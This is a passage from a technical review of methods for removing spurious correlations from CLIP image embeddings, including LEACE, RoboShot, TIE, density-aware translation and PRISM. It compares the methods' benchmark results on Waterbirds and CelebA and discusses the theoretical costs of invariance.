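| ViT-B/32, rebuilt from all 50 concepts | 39.0% | 85.5% |
| ViT-B/32, background concepts removed | 60.7% | 89.6% |
| ViT-L/14 (LAION), unchanged | 47.9% | 73.5% |
| ViT-L/14 (LAION), random vectors removed | 45.1% | 72.0% |
| ViT-L/14 (LAION), background heads removed | 68.0% | 81.8% |
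| ViT-L/14 (LAION), background vectors removed | 70.6% | 82.7% |

Controls in both studies show that the gains depend on which components the methods removed. Rebuilding the embeddings from 50 concepts accounted for less than one point of the gain in one study, and removing random vectors made the results worse in the other. Removing single vectors instead of whole heads added only 2.6 points, so the coarser edit already provided most of SITH's advantage over the unchanged model.

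The concept method's results were much less convincing on other data. On CelebA, with eyeglasses as the spurious attribute, worst-group accuracy rose only from 74.2% to 75.1%. On iWildCam, another collection of wildlife photographs, accuracy rose from 6.2% to 18.8%, but the average accuracy per species was only 0.6%. With 182 species, a model that gave the same answer for every image would have about the same per-species average, so the improvement may only reflect more frequent guesses of a common species.

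Unlike the calibrated projection, these edits change the image embeddings, so they also affect any classifier later trained on them. In SITH, a direction can remain in the final embedding even after its strength is set to zero, because other heads and the parts of the encoder that SITH does not edit can still write along it. Neither study's Waterbirds result shows how well a new classifier could recover the background after the edits.

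### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition for hiding an attribute from linear classifiers. No linear predictor can achieve a lower expected convex loss than a constant guess if and only if the average embedding is the same for every value of the attribute. Ordinary linear probes minimise this kind of loss.

One direction of the proof uses the convexity of the loss, which makes the average loss over the green rooms at least the loss at their average prediction, and likewise for the red rooms. A linear classifier's average prediction is its prediction for the average embedding. So if green and red rooms have the same average embedding, the classifier does no better than if it gave every room its prediction for that embedding.

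The method, also called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible in mean squared distance. For an attribute with two values, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two average embeddings, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which we can assume has an inverse. The formula then reduces to

$$
r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta .
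$$

The fraction is a linear estimate of the attribute, and the method subtracts that multiple of $\delta$, so it removes only one direction. This is consistent with the SPD results, where removing one direction barely affected a gender probe, because SPD removes the direction given by a classifier's weights, and the averages can still differ along other directions. SPD needs to remove many directions partly because of how it chooses them.

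The guarantee holds exactly on the data used to compute the averages, but only approximately on new images. It also doesn't rule out recovering the attribute in other ways. Suppose that 95% of bedrooms are green and 95% of kitchens are red in the earlier example, where the embedding has one coordinate for the room and one for the wall colour. Then $\delta=(1.8,\,2)$, and LEACE turns an embedding $(r,c)$ into $(r-0.9c,\,0)$.

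| Room | Share of images | Original embedding | Remaining coordinate after LEACE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Green bedroom | 47.5% | (1, 1) | 0.1 |
| Red kitchen | 47.5% | (−1, −1) | −0.1 |
| Red bedroom | 2.5% | (1, −1) | 1.9 |
| Green kitchen | 2.5% | (−1, 1) | −1.9 |

Green and red rooms now both average zero, so a linear probe trained to predict colour would learn to give the same answer for every image. But the four values are different, so a nonlinear classifier could recover the colour perfectly. Among bedrooms alone, even a linear classifier could do so, with a threshold between 0.1 and 1.9. The rule "positive means green" is also right for 95% of images, because a positive value means a bedroom and most bedrooms are green. The guarantee covers convex losses, not accuracy, so it does not exclude this rule.

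In the example, the distance between a typical bedroom and a typical kitchen also shrinks from 2 to 0.2 along the room coordinate, so a little noise could make them hard to tell apart.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that when the task and the attribute each have two values and are correlated, embeddings cannot have the same average for both values of the attribute, both overall and within each task label, and still keep a linear signal for the task. They also applied LEACE to embeddings from four vision models, using 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. In all four models, the attribute remained detectable among images with the same task label. The more strongly the two attributes were correlated, the more the results of testing all images together differed from those of testing within each label.

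Their medical example shows how a standard check can mislead. The task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays while hiding the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, the tube could still be detected from the embeddings among patients with the same diagnosis. The standard check missed this because predicting the tube from the embeddings worked less well than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which would suggest that the embeddings contained no further information about the tube.

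He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each class instead. In the rooms example, it would delete the colour coordinate and leave the room coordinate intact. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost with ordinary LEACE, and a similar amount of information about the tube remained within each diagnosis. It requires labels for both the task and the attribute, which a user with only sentences lacks.

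Even when an attribute's groups have equal averages within each class, a nonlinear classifier may still recover the attribute. For example, among bedrooms, a coordinate might always be 0 for green walls but equally often −1 and 1 for red ones. Both colours average zero, yet a classifier that checks the distance from zero identifies the colour every time. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that aims to prevent this kind of recovery as well. In its experiments, which include removing gender from word embeddings, recovery became steadily harder as the method kept fewer dimensions, but keeping fewer dimensions also leaves less room for other information.

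The probes used to test SPD on CLIP's embeddings were all linear, so a more flexible classifier might predict gender more accurately than the 59.3% measured after ten removals. A stricter test would train a small neural network on the projected embeddings and measure its accuracy separately within each class.

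## Correcting each image at prediction time

Other methods adjust an image's embedding or its similarity scores after CLIP encodes the image and before choosing a class. RoboShot deletes the attribute's directions from the image embedding. TIE shifts the embedding by an amount that depends on the image's background. Density-aware translation lowers an image's score for a group, such as waterbirds on land, if its embedding lies outside the region that example images of that group occupy.

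On Waterbirds with a ViT-L/14 encoder, zero-shot worst-group accuracy rose from 32% to 45% with RoboShot, 79% with TIE and 83% with density-aware translation. However, these methods use different information. TIE's 79% depends on knowing the background of every test image, and density-aware translation uses labelled photographs of every combination of bird and background.

### RoboShot

*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) introduces RoboShot, a method for users who cannot say in advance what the bias is. RoboShot prompts a language model for misleading differences between the classes and, separately, for their true visual differences. For waterbirds and landbirds, the misleading pair might be "water background" and "land background", and the true pair "long beak" and "short beak". RoboShot subtracts one phrase's text embedding from the other's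 to get a direction, which is harmful if the pair is misleading and helpful if it is true. It then replaces each set of directions, harmful and helpful, with perpendicular directions of length one that span the same space.

For each harmful direction $v$, and then for each helpful direction $u$, RoboShot updates the image embedding $x$:

$$
x\leftarrow x-(v\cdot x)\,v,\qquad x\leftarrow x+(u\cdot x)\,u .
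$$

The first step deletes whatever lies along $v$, and the second doubles whatever lies along $u$. Ordinary zero-shot classification follows.

Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a landbird over water. The first coordinate is positive for water and negative for land, and the second is positive for a landbird and negative for a waterbird. The image is $(0.7,0.3)$, and the class descriptions are $(-0.4,0.6)$ for a landbird and $(0.4,-0.6)$ for a waterbird. The image's dot product is −0.10 with the landbird description and 0.10 with the waterbird description, so CLIP wrongly predicts "waterbird". Removing $(0.9,0.1)$, a slightly inaccurate estimate of the background direction, leaves about $(-0.02,0.22)$. The dot products become 0.14 for landbird and −0.14 for waterbird, which corrects the prediction. Strengthening the direction $(0.1,0.9)$ then widens the gap between them.

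For zero-shot classification, RoboShot is another fixed linear correction, because a matching linear edit to the class descriptions would give the same predictions, just as it would for an orthogonal projection. RoboShot adds the language model's list and the strengthening step.

The theory behind RoboShot assumes that every embedding is a sum of $k$ perpendicular concepts, each harmful, helpful or irrelevant. A harmful text direction has a fixed weight $\gamma$ on its intended concept and random errors, with standard deviation $\sigma$ and mean zero, on the other $k-1$. With a single harmful direction, the share of the harmful component that survives removal is, on average, at most

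$$
\frac{(k-1)\sigma^2}{\gamma^2+(k-1)\sigma^2}.
$$

In an artificial test with three concepts, RoboShot worked well until the noise reached 10% to 20% of the signal. With $\gamma=1$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the formula gives a surviving share of 7% for three concepts but 95% for 512 concepts with the same noise on each, so the artificial test is weak evidence about a space as large as CLIP's. The averages are over many random text directions, so they also hide errors in the one fixed set a user has. If "water background" also suggests waterbirds, removing it deletes some information about the bird from every image.

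Averaging over several phrases can reduce such errors. When Adila and colleagues removed only the directions for "land" and "water", worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 29.6% to 31.5%. It reached 55.1% when they replaced each word's embedding with an average over related concepts, although average accuracy fell from 87.1% to 78.8%.

In the main experiments, most of the benefit on Waterbirds came from removing harmful directions. With a ViT-B/32 encoder, removing them raised worst-group accuracy from 27.9% to 50.4%, strengthening helpful ones alone raised it to 30.2%, and doing both raised it to 54.4%. With ALIGN, another model trained on image-text pairs, RoboShot lowered worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 41.0% and average accuracy from 72.0% to 50.9%. Adila and colleagues found that ALIGN's embeddings of the harmful and helpful phrases were nearly indistinguishable, so the two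 steps worked against each other.

The choice of language model also matters. The 54.4% came from ChatGPT's lists, while lists from three weaker models gave 32.4% to 39.9%. Adila and colleagues conclude that RoboShot beats plain zero-shot classification even with weaker language models, but their figures contradict this for some datasets. With Flan-T5, for example, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 72.7% to 68.2%.

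### TIE and the size of its shift

RoboShot removes each image embedding's component along the attribute's direction. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, Lu, Chai and Wang (2025) argue that this distorts the distribution of the embeddings and works well only if the direction is very accurate. Their method, TIE, subtracts the same vector from all images with the same background, which preserves the differences between those images.

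The derivation starts from a fixed classifier. Let $w$ be the waterbird description's embedding minus the landbird's, so that a positive score $w\cdot h$ means "waterbird" for an image embedding $h$. Among images on one background, suppose that scores follow a bell curve with mean $m_+$ for waterbirds and $m_-$ for landbirds, with the same standard deviation $s$. Adding a vector to these embeddings changes every score by some amount $t$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the two accuracies add up to

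$$
\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_+ + t}{s}\right)+\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m_- + t}{s}\right).
$$

Setting the derivative to zero requires the two bell curves to have the same height at the decision boundary. Since $m_+$ and $m_-$ differ, the boundary must lie halfway between the shifted means, which gives

$$
t=-\frac{m_+ + m_-}{2}.
$$

Lu and colleagues use a model in which an embedding has one coordinate for the background, with mean $a=\pm1$, and one for the bird, with mean $y=\pm1$. For a given background, averaging over the two birds gives $(a,0,\dots,0)$. Subtracting that vector moves the midpoint between the birds onto the decision boundary.

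In practice, TIE estimates the vector from text. Let $v_a$ be the embedding of a sentence such as "a photo with a water background", scaled to length one. The corrected embedding is

$$
h'=h-\lambda_a v_a,\qquad \lambda_a=\mathbb{E}\,[\,h\cdot v_a\mid a\,],
$$

so the size of the shift is the average length of the images' projections onto that sentence's embedding. The ideal size would give both birds equal weight, which requires class labels. Lu and colleagues use the plain average instead because they found no significant difference between the two birds' projections on Waterbirds. That does not prove the averages are equal, but when they tried a range of sizes, the estimated one gave nearly the best worst-group accuracy.

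TIE in effect uses a separate decision threshold for each background, because the corrected score is $w\cdot h-\lambda_a\,w\cdot v_a$ and the second term is the same for every image on background $a$. In Chuang and colleagues' measurements, for example, a land sentence was more similar to "landbird" than to "waterbird" by 0.10, so subtracting $\lambda$ times the sentence's embedding would raise the waterbird score by $0.10\lambda$ relative to the landbird score. This also limits the claim that the attribute's direction is optimal, because the derivation determines only $t$, and any vector that changes the scores by the same amount would give the same predictions.

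To choose the right threshold, TIE requires the background label of every test image. A variant called TIE* uses CLIP to predict this label by zero-shot classification, with one sentence per background. A wrong label can make the final prediction worse. If CLIP classifies the background of a waterbird on land as water, TIE* lowers the image's waterbird score when it should raise it. Such errors may be common for waterbirds on land, because a duck can make an image's embedding more similar to that of a sentence about water.

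### Density-aware translation

*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the uneven spread of CLIP's embeddings. Earlier work had found that common kinds of image lie near the centre of the distribution and rare ones further out. Cosine similarity does not account for how widely a group's embeddings spread in each direction.

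They describe a group's embeddings with the Kent distribution, a kind of bell curve on a sphere with elliptical contours. The log density at an embedding $z$ is

$$
\log p(z)=\kappa\,\gamma_1\cdot z+\beta\big[(\gamma_2\cdot z)^2-(\gamma_3\cdot z)^2\big]-\log C ,
$$

where $\gamma_1$ points to the group's centre, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$ are perpendicular directions, $\kappa$ sets how tightly the group clusters, $\beta$ sets how elongated it is, and $C$ is a constant. If the description points along $\gamma_1$, cosine similarity captures only the first term. Take two embeddings equally similar to the description, one displaced by $r$ along $\gamma_2$ and the other by $r$ along $\gamma_3$. Their cosines are equal, but their log densities differ by $2\beta r^2$, so one is a more typical member of the group.

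A similar effect could make CLIP misrank rare combinations of bird and background. "A photo of a waterbird" is closer to landbirds on water than to waterbirds on land when distance is measured relative to each group's spread. However, the proof shows only that cosine similarity can misrank images, not that uneven spread causes CLIP's errors on Waterbirds. Those errors could also come from the background content of the class descriptions.

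Density-aware translation (DAT) estimates density from a small set of reference images for each group. It finds the $k$ reference embeddings nearest to $z$. If $d_k(\cdot)$ is the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest reference embedding, the sparsity of $z$ relative to group $(y,a)$ is

$$
D_{y,a}(z)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(z)}\frac{d_k(z)}{d_k(o)} .
$$

A value near 1 means that $z$ has neighbours about as close as theirs are, and a larger value means that it lies in a sparser region. DAT then divides the image's similarity to the group's description, $s_{y,a}$, by a power of this number:

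$$
\tilde s_{y,a}=\frac{s_{y,a}}{(D_{y,a}+\varepsilon)^{\lambda}},
$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For each class, DAT also averages the corrected group scores with the ordinary class score. It predicts the class with the highest score of either kind, so it does not need the background of the test image.

The strength $\lambda$ determines how much the text still affects the prediction. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues set it to 10 for Waterbirds. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.25 and 0.24 to two group descriptions, with $D=1.02$ for the first and 1.00 for the second. The first score falls to about 0.205 and the second stays at 0.24. A 2% difference in sparsity outweighs a 4% difference in similarity, so the method can behave much like a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the reference images.

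The density measurements only partly fit the proposed explanation. Landbirds on water had a lower $D$ against their own group's references than against those of waterbirds on water, as the method requires. But waterbirds on land had a higher $D$ against their own group's references than against those of landbirds on water, so the formula penalises the correct group more. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues do not explain why accuracy improves anyway.

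### Results on the same benchmarks

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues use the same benchmarks as Lu and colleagues and report the same baseline figures, so their results can be compared. The table gives worst-group accuracy. DAT* is a variant in which CLIP infers the attribute of each reference image.

| Method | Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-B/32 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 |
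|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot | 41.4% | 31.9% | 35.4% | 78.9% | 73.4% | 69.7% |
| RoboShot | 54.4% | 45.2% | 26.6% | 80.5% | 82.6% | 74.0% |
| TIE | 71.4% | 78.8% | 53.0% | 82.6% | 84.6% | 75.3% |
| TIE* | 61.2% | 61.6% | 34.1% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 75.3% |
| DAT | 75.1% | 83.3% | 75.1% | 78.5% | 84.9% | 80.8% |
| DAT* | 64.0% | 79.8% | 63.7% | 78.5% | 84.9% | 78.5% |

RoboShot's 26.6% comes from Lu and colleagues. The later paper lists 69.6%, which is probably a copying error because the gap it reports between average and worst-group accuracy fits only 26.6%.

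DAT did best on Waterbirds with all three encoders. Its advantage was less consistent on CelebA. With ViT-B/32 it did slightly worse than uncorrected CLIP and four points worse than TIE, and with ViT-L/14 it was almost level with TIE.

TIE scored 17 points higher on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14 when it was given the true background labels. True labels made little difference on CelebA, where the attribute is gender, presumably because CLIP recognises gender in portraits more reliably than it recognises backgrounds. Lu and colleagues also trained a small separate network to recognise backgrounds. With 1,000 labelled training images, this network brought TIE's accuracy with ViT-B/32 close to its accuracy with true labels.

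TIE performed poorly on Waterbirds with the ResNet-50, while the calibrated projection of class descriptions reached 64.8%. Lu and colleagues suspect that the text direction matches the image direction poorly in that model. Averaging five phrases for each background raised TIE* from 34.1% to 38.6%, so better wording helped only a little.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used a much simpler correction. They subtracted the average embedding from images and from text, which reduces the modality gap, and used descriptions that named both the bird and the background. With ViT-L/14, this reached 66.5% on Waterbirds, better than RoboShot and TIE*.

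Two further tests had mixed results. On chest X-rays, where the task is to detect pneumonia and the attribute is the patient's sex, worst-group accuracy was 44.8% for zero-shot classification, 52.2% for TIE and 65.2% for DAT. On satellite images of 62 kinds of site, the worst region's accuracy rose from 18.1% to 20.2% with TIE, 27.8% with DAT and only 18.6% with DAT*.

### Whether density-aware translation is zero-shot

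Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call DAT zero-shot because it does not update CLIP and uses the reference images only to estimate density. They fairly point out that TIE's public code also uses training images to set the size of its shift. But TIE needs no class labels for those images, while DAT sorts its reference images by both class and attribute. DAT* infers the attribute but still needs the class labels.

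On Waterbirds, the reference set contains 56 training images per group. Only 56 training images show waterbirds on land, the rarest combination, so DAT uses all of them. Although DAT trains no weights, it is more accurately called a few-shot method, one that learns from a small number of labelled examples.

DAT should therefore be compared with other few-shot methods. Yang and colleagues, also using ViT-L/14, reached 86.5% on Waterbirds by training word vectors on 53 labelled images per group. Their three-point lead over DAT is uncertain because the studies' prompts and model versions differ, but DAT has no clear advantage over ordinary learning from the same amount of data. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues do not compare DAT with a linear probe trained on the reference images.

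The density formula matters less than having those reference images. With ViT-B/32, replacing $D$ with the plain distance to the tenth-nearest reference image still gave 71.5%, compared with 75.1% for the full method. DAT's worst-group accuracy also stayed within about a point of the original for all three encoders when 15% of the reference images were assigned to the wrong group.

### Corrections learned from generated descriptions

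*PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) learns the correction without images. It uses a language model to list likely biases from the class names and to write scene descriptions that combine every class with every suspected attribute. PRISM then uses these descriptions to learn a matrix $P$. The loss pulls together descriptions of the same class with different attributes, such as a waterbird in a forest and a waterbird on a lake. It also pushes apart descriptions of different classes with the same attribute whenever their similarity exceeds a set margin. PRISM applies $P$ to both image and class embeddings, whereas RoboShot and TIE leave the class embeddings unchanged.

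With ViT-L/14, PRISM raised worst-group accuracy from 36.4% to 84.2% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 84.0% on CelebA. PRISM roughly matched DAT on Waterbirds without using any reference photographs, although the studies used different baselines. With a ResNet-50, PRISM reached 70.2% on Waterbirds, below the calibrated projection's 74.0%.

PRISM depends even more on the language model than RoboShot does. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.0% with descriptions from GPT-4o but 58.9% with those from a Llama model, which is worse than CLIP without correction. The best margin was 0.6 on both datasets, but Molahasani and colleagues needed labelled images to find it. A user with only class names could not check whether the descriptions or the margin suited the task.

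Prompt-driven feature refinement, which selects stable embedding channels with the help of a language model's list of domains, also requires no images.

### What each method requires

The methods differ in who names the bias, whether they need its value in each test image, and whether they need example images.

| Method | Who names the bias | Attribute of each test image | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|
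| RoboShot | A language model | Not needed | None |
| TIE | The user | Needed | Images with attribute labels, to set the size of the shift |
| TIE* | The user | Inferred by CLIP | Unlabelled images, to set the size of the shift |
| DAT | The user | Not needed | Images of every group, with class and attribute labels |
| DAT* | The user | Not needed | Images of every group, with class labels |
| PRISM | A language model | Not needed | None to learn the matrix |
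| Prompt-driven feature refinement | A language model | Not needed | None |

These requirements rule out some methods when a combination is absent from the data. The coloured-wall houses contain no red bedroom in training, so DAT would have no reference images for that group. Its algorithm then treats the sparsity as infinite, which reduces the score for "red bedroom" to zero. TIE* could still estimate the shift for red walls, but only from kitchens.

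## Why complete invariance is costly and hard to verify

If an attribute is correlated with the label, an embedding that is completely independent of the attribute cannot predict the label well on the same data. When 95% of bedrooms are green and 95% of kitchens are red, independence from wall colour forces an error rate of at least 45%. Independence within each class does not force these errors when the room itself is recognisable, so it is usually the better goal for a correction. It is still the wrong goal if the attribute helps to define the class, and someone has to suspect an attribute before they can test for independence from it.

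### The cost of strict independence

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of bedrooms and kitchens. Then 95% of the green rooms are bedrooms, and so are 5% of the red ones. A prediction that is independent of wall colour must be "bedroom" for the same share $q$ of green rooms as of red rooms. If that share differs from the true share of bedrooms, at least that many answers are wrong. The error rate is therefore at least $|0.95-q|$ among green rooms and $|q-0.05|$ among red ones, and the average is

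$$
\tfrac12\big(|0.95-q|+|q-0.05|\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,(0.95-0.05)=0.45 .
$$

A perfect room classifier fails the independence condition because it labels 95% of green rooms as bedrooms but only 5% of red ones. A classifier that uses only the room can meet the condition only by guessing, which gives an error rate of 50%. Reaching 45% requires using wall colour. For example, a classifier could meet the condition by labelling every red bedroom and green kitchen correctly and mislabelling 45 of every 95 green bedrooms and 45 of every 95 red kitchens.

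The general bound comes from research on fairness. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that for a label and an attribute with two values each, the error rates $\mathrm{Err}_0$ and $\mathrm{Err}_1$ of the two attribute groups satisfy

$$
\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1\;\ge\;\big|P(Y{=}1\mid A{=}0)-P(Y{=}1\mid A{=}1)\big|-\big|P(\hat Y{=}1\mid A{=}0)-P(\hat Y{=}1\mid A{=}1)\big| .
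$$

The last term is zero if the prediction $\hat Y$ is independent of the attribute. If the embedding itself is independent of the attribute, the term is zero for every classifier built on it. The minimum error is lower when independence is only partial. For example, a classifier that answers "bedroom" for 60% of green rooms and 40% of red ones could have an average error as low as 35%.

Making features invariant to an attribute can add little error when the attribute is only weakly correlated with the label. Zhao and Gordon predicted whether people in a US census sample earned at least $50,000, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. They penalised their network when a second network could infer gender from its features. A moderate penalty cut the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much from 18.9 to 3.2 percentage points, and raised the overall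 error only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the gap only to 2.8 points but raised the error to 20.1%.

Independence within each class permits perfect accuracy. A perfect classifier predicts "bedroom" for every bedroom, green or red, so its prediction does not depend on colour once the room type is known. An embedding that records only the room type also meets this condition, even in the biased dataset. A correction should therefore keep the class fixed and compare "a bedroom with red walls" with "a bedroom with green walls", rather than try to make all green rooms look like all red ones.

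Ignoring a spurious attribute can lower accuracy on biased data when the intended property is hard to recognise. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small images with four added cues, such as a border and a colour tint. Each cue agreed with the label 95% of the time. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on images with the same bias and 0% on the worst group. Randomising all four cues in training raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%. Networks could reach only about 73% accuracy from the animals alone, so ignoring the cues lowered accuracy on the biased data by about 26 points.

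### Captions as domain-independent views

In *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) asked what an embedding needs so that a classifier trained in one domain works in every other. They assumed unlimited training data and judged each embedding by the worst classifier among those that fit the training domain as well as possible. Their theory also assumes that the best answer for a given image is the same in every domain, and that every answer occurs in every domain.

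Under these assumptions, they proved that an embedding is optimal exactly when it meets two conditions. It must retain the information needed to predict the label in all domains, and the set of values it can take must be the same in each domain $d$:

$$
\operatorname{supp}P(Z\mid D=d)=\operatorname{supp}P(Z)\quad\text{for all } d .
$$

This second condition is weaker than independence because it doesn't depend on how often each value occurs. If green rooms and red rooms are the two domains, an embedding that encodes only the room type takes the values "bedroom" and "kitchen" in both. It meets the condition despite the 95% correlation and avoids the 45% error. In the coloured-wall houses, however, every bedroom in training is green, so the red domain contains no bedrooms and the assumption that every answer occurs in every domain fails.

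Captions can be used to learn such an embedding without labels. A photograph and a sketch of a dog may both have the caption "a dog running", which describes the subject but not the style. Ruan and colleagues treat the caption $C$ as another view of the image. They choose the embedding $Z$ that maximises the mutual information $I(C;Z)$, which measures how much information the caption and embedding share, while keeping the set of embedding values the same across domains. They prove that this gives an optimal embedding if captions preserve what the task needs and every domain has the same set of possible captions.

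CLIP meets these conditions only partly. Its contrastive loss encourages the embedding to retain information about the caption, but it does not make the embeddings cover the same values across domains. Captions also sometimes name the domain, as Ruan and colleagues acknowledge, giving "sketch" as an example. The theory offers a reason why CLIP is more robust than models trained only on images, but it does not predict that CLIP's embeddings are invariant.

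Imperfect captions may still be useful. Ruan and colleagues tested this on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of subject, by replacing captions with other images of the same class. Training worked very well even when only 10% of these images could come from any domain and the other 90% came from the original image's own domain. However, this training explicitly penalized domain information, which CLIP's training does not do.

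No embedding can be good for every possible new domain. Ruan and colleagues proved that if an embedding chosen from one domain beats a constant embedding in some new domain with unfamiliar images, it does worse than the constant one in many other new domains. The training data don't determine which class an unfamiliar kind of image belongs to, so an embedding that suits one possible labeling is wrong for another. Doing well in a new domain therefore requires some knowledge of it or assumptions about it.

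They also added the domain penalty to a pretrained CLIP ViT-B/32 by training a small network on top of it. The table gives accuracy in the test domain.

| Training | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original CLIP embedding | 93.7% | 79.6% | 36.9% | 52.8% |
| Domain penalty, test domain withheld | 94.9% | 80.0% | 40.6% | 53.7% |
| Domain penalty, test domain included | 97.2% | 86.3% | 76.5% | 66.7% |

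The penalty helped a little, but including the test domain helped much more, especially on the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita. Part of that advantage comes from ordinary learning on labelled examples, because the result in the last row used labels from the test domain. With a smaller CLIP model, fine-tuning without the penalty gave the same improvement on Terra Incognita, so the penalty may not explain the gain there.

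### Should the features or only the classifier ignore the domain?

In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that CLIP's features should keep information about the domain. Forcing the whole encoder to discard it could erase useful knowledge from pretraining, and they think a model can disregard a style more reliably if it can recognise that style. Their method, CLIP-DCA, adds a second output layer to the image encoder. One layer learns to match class names and the other to match descriptions of style, and another loss discourages overlap between them. The model uses only the class layer for prediction.

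To teach the model about styles, they generated 4,096 images in 512 styles, such as pixel art, without specifying any object. Testing CLIP on unfamiliar domains is also difficult because its web training data probably include most kinds of picture, so they first trained CLIP not to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise. This reduced its zero-shot accuracy across 33 other datasets from 51.1% to 45.5%. They then fine-tuned the weakened model on ImageNet and tested it on the same 33 datasets.

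| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet only | ImageNet and captioned photographs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 43.6% | 49.0% |
| Encoder trained to hide the domain | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| CLIP-DCA | 48.6% | 52.1% |

Training the encoder to hide the domain was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and CLIP-DCA was better than both. Recognising styles barely helped on its own, as adding only the style descriptions to ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 49.0% to 49.1%. Separating the two output layers as well raised it to 50.8%. These results support the second half of the argument, that the classifier should ignore style, more clearly than the first.

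The separation is also weaker than statistical independence. As Son and colleagues describe it, the loss penalises correlation between each coordinate of the class layer and the same coordinate of the style layer. The first class coordinate could therefore be identical to the second style coordinate without penalty. Higher accuracy shows that the method is useful, but the class layer could still contain information about style.

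In *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue instead that using CLIP's image embeddings to guide training passes on their domain information, and that the image encoder should learn from text alone. They measured how much various embeddings reveal about the domain, and found a substantial amount of domain information in those from image encoders but almost none in those from text encoders, even when captions included details of style.

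Their method gives each class a fixed target, or anchor, which is the text embedding $t_k$ of a sentence such as "a photo of a dog". One loss makes each image embedding more similar to its own anchor than to the others. Two more use the average embedding $\bar z_k$ of the images of class $k$ in a training batch:

$$
L_{\text{comp}}=-\frac1K\sum_k\lVert\bar z_k\rVert,\qquad
L_{\text{align}}=-\frac1K\sum_k\cos(t_k,\bar z_k),
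$$

where $K$ is the number of classes in the batch. Every embedding has length one, so their average is longest when they all point the same way. The first loss therefore draws images of a class together, and the second draws their average towards the anchor. If all bedrooms ended up with the same embedding, it could not reveal their wall colour, so the method aims at independence within each class.

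Lyou and colleagues trained on several domains and tested on another. With a CLIP ViT-B/16, their method averaged 86.3% accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 79.2% for the best earlier method they list. On NICO++, a benchmark of unfamiliar backgrounds and conditions, it reached 97.5%, while a linear probe reached 90.2%. Adding guidance from CLIP's image embeddings consistently lowered accuracy.

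Much of this benefit does not require language. An anchor from any encoder is the same for every image of its class, so it cannot pass on an individual image's domain. Lyou and colleagues tested how much the anchors' meaning matters by replacing them with fixed random vectors. These are the results with a ResNet-50.

| Anchors | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random vectors | 95.5% | 76.6% | 36.4% |
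| CLIP text embeddings | 96.9% | 79.0% | 58.3% |

Random anchors did nearly as well as text anchors on PACS and OfficeHome but much worse on DomainNet, which has 345 classes. Text probably helps there because it places related classes near each other.

The method cannot be expected to correct a bias that has no exceptions in the training data. If every training bedroom has green walls, an encoder could minimise all three losses by mapping every room with green walls to the "bedroom" anchor. The benchmarks avoid this problem by providing the same classes in several domains.

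The two studies contradict each other less than their claims suggest. Lyou and colleagues mostly tested familiar classes in new domains, where discarding everything except the class does little harm. Son and colleagues tested 33 datasets with many different classes, where details that are unnecessary for ImageNet may be useful. When Lyou and colleagues tested unseen classes, their method reached 78.8% and the original CLIP reached 77.6%, so their method had not destroyed CLIP's general knowledge. A team that needs one classifier could reasonably try to remove domain information from its features, but features meant for many later tasks should probably keep it. Neither study shows which approach is better when a spurious attribute is strongly correlated with the label.

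### Attributes that define the class

An attribute such as colour may be irrelevant to one class and essential to another. Suppose every ripe tomato in a dataset is red and every unripe one is green, while every bedroom has red walls and every kitchen has green walls. Colour predicts the label equally well in both cases, but it is good evidence of ripeness and only a shortcut for identifying rooms.

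None of the three kinds of invariance distinguishes these cases. Overall independence would reduce the tomato classifier to chance accuracy. Independence within each class would hold even for an embedding that encoded only colour, because all ripe tomatoes have the same colour. Requiring an unchanged prediction would penalise the classifier for responding to ripeness. Someone who knows the task has to decide which changes should leave the label unchanged.

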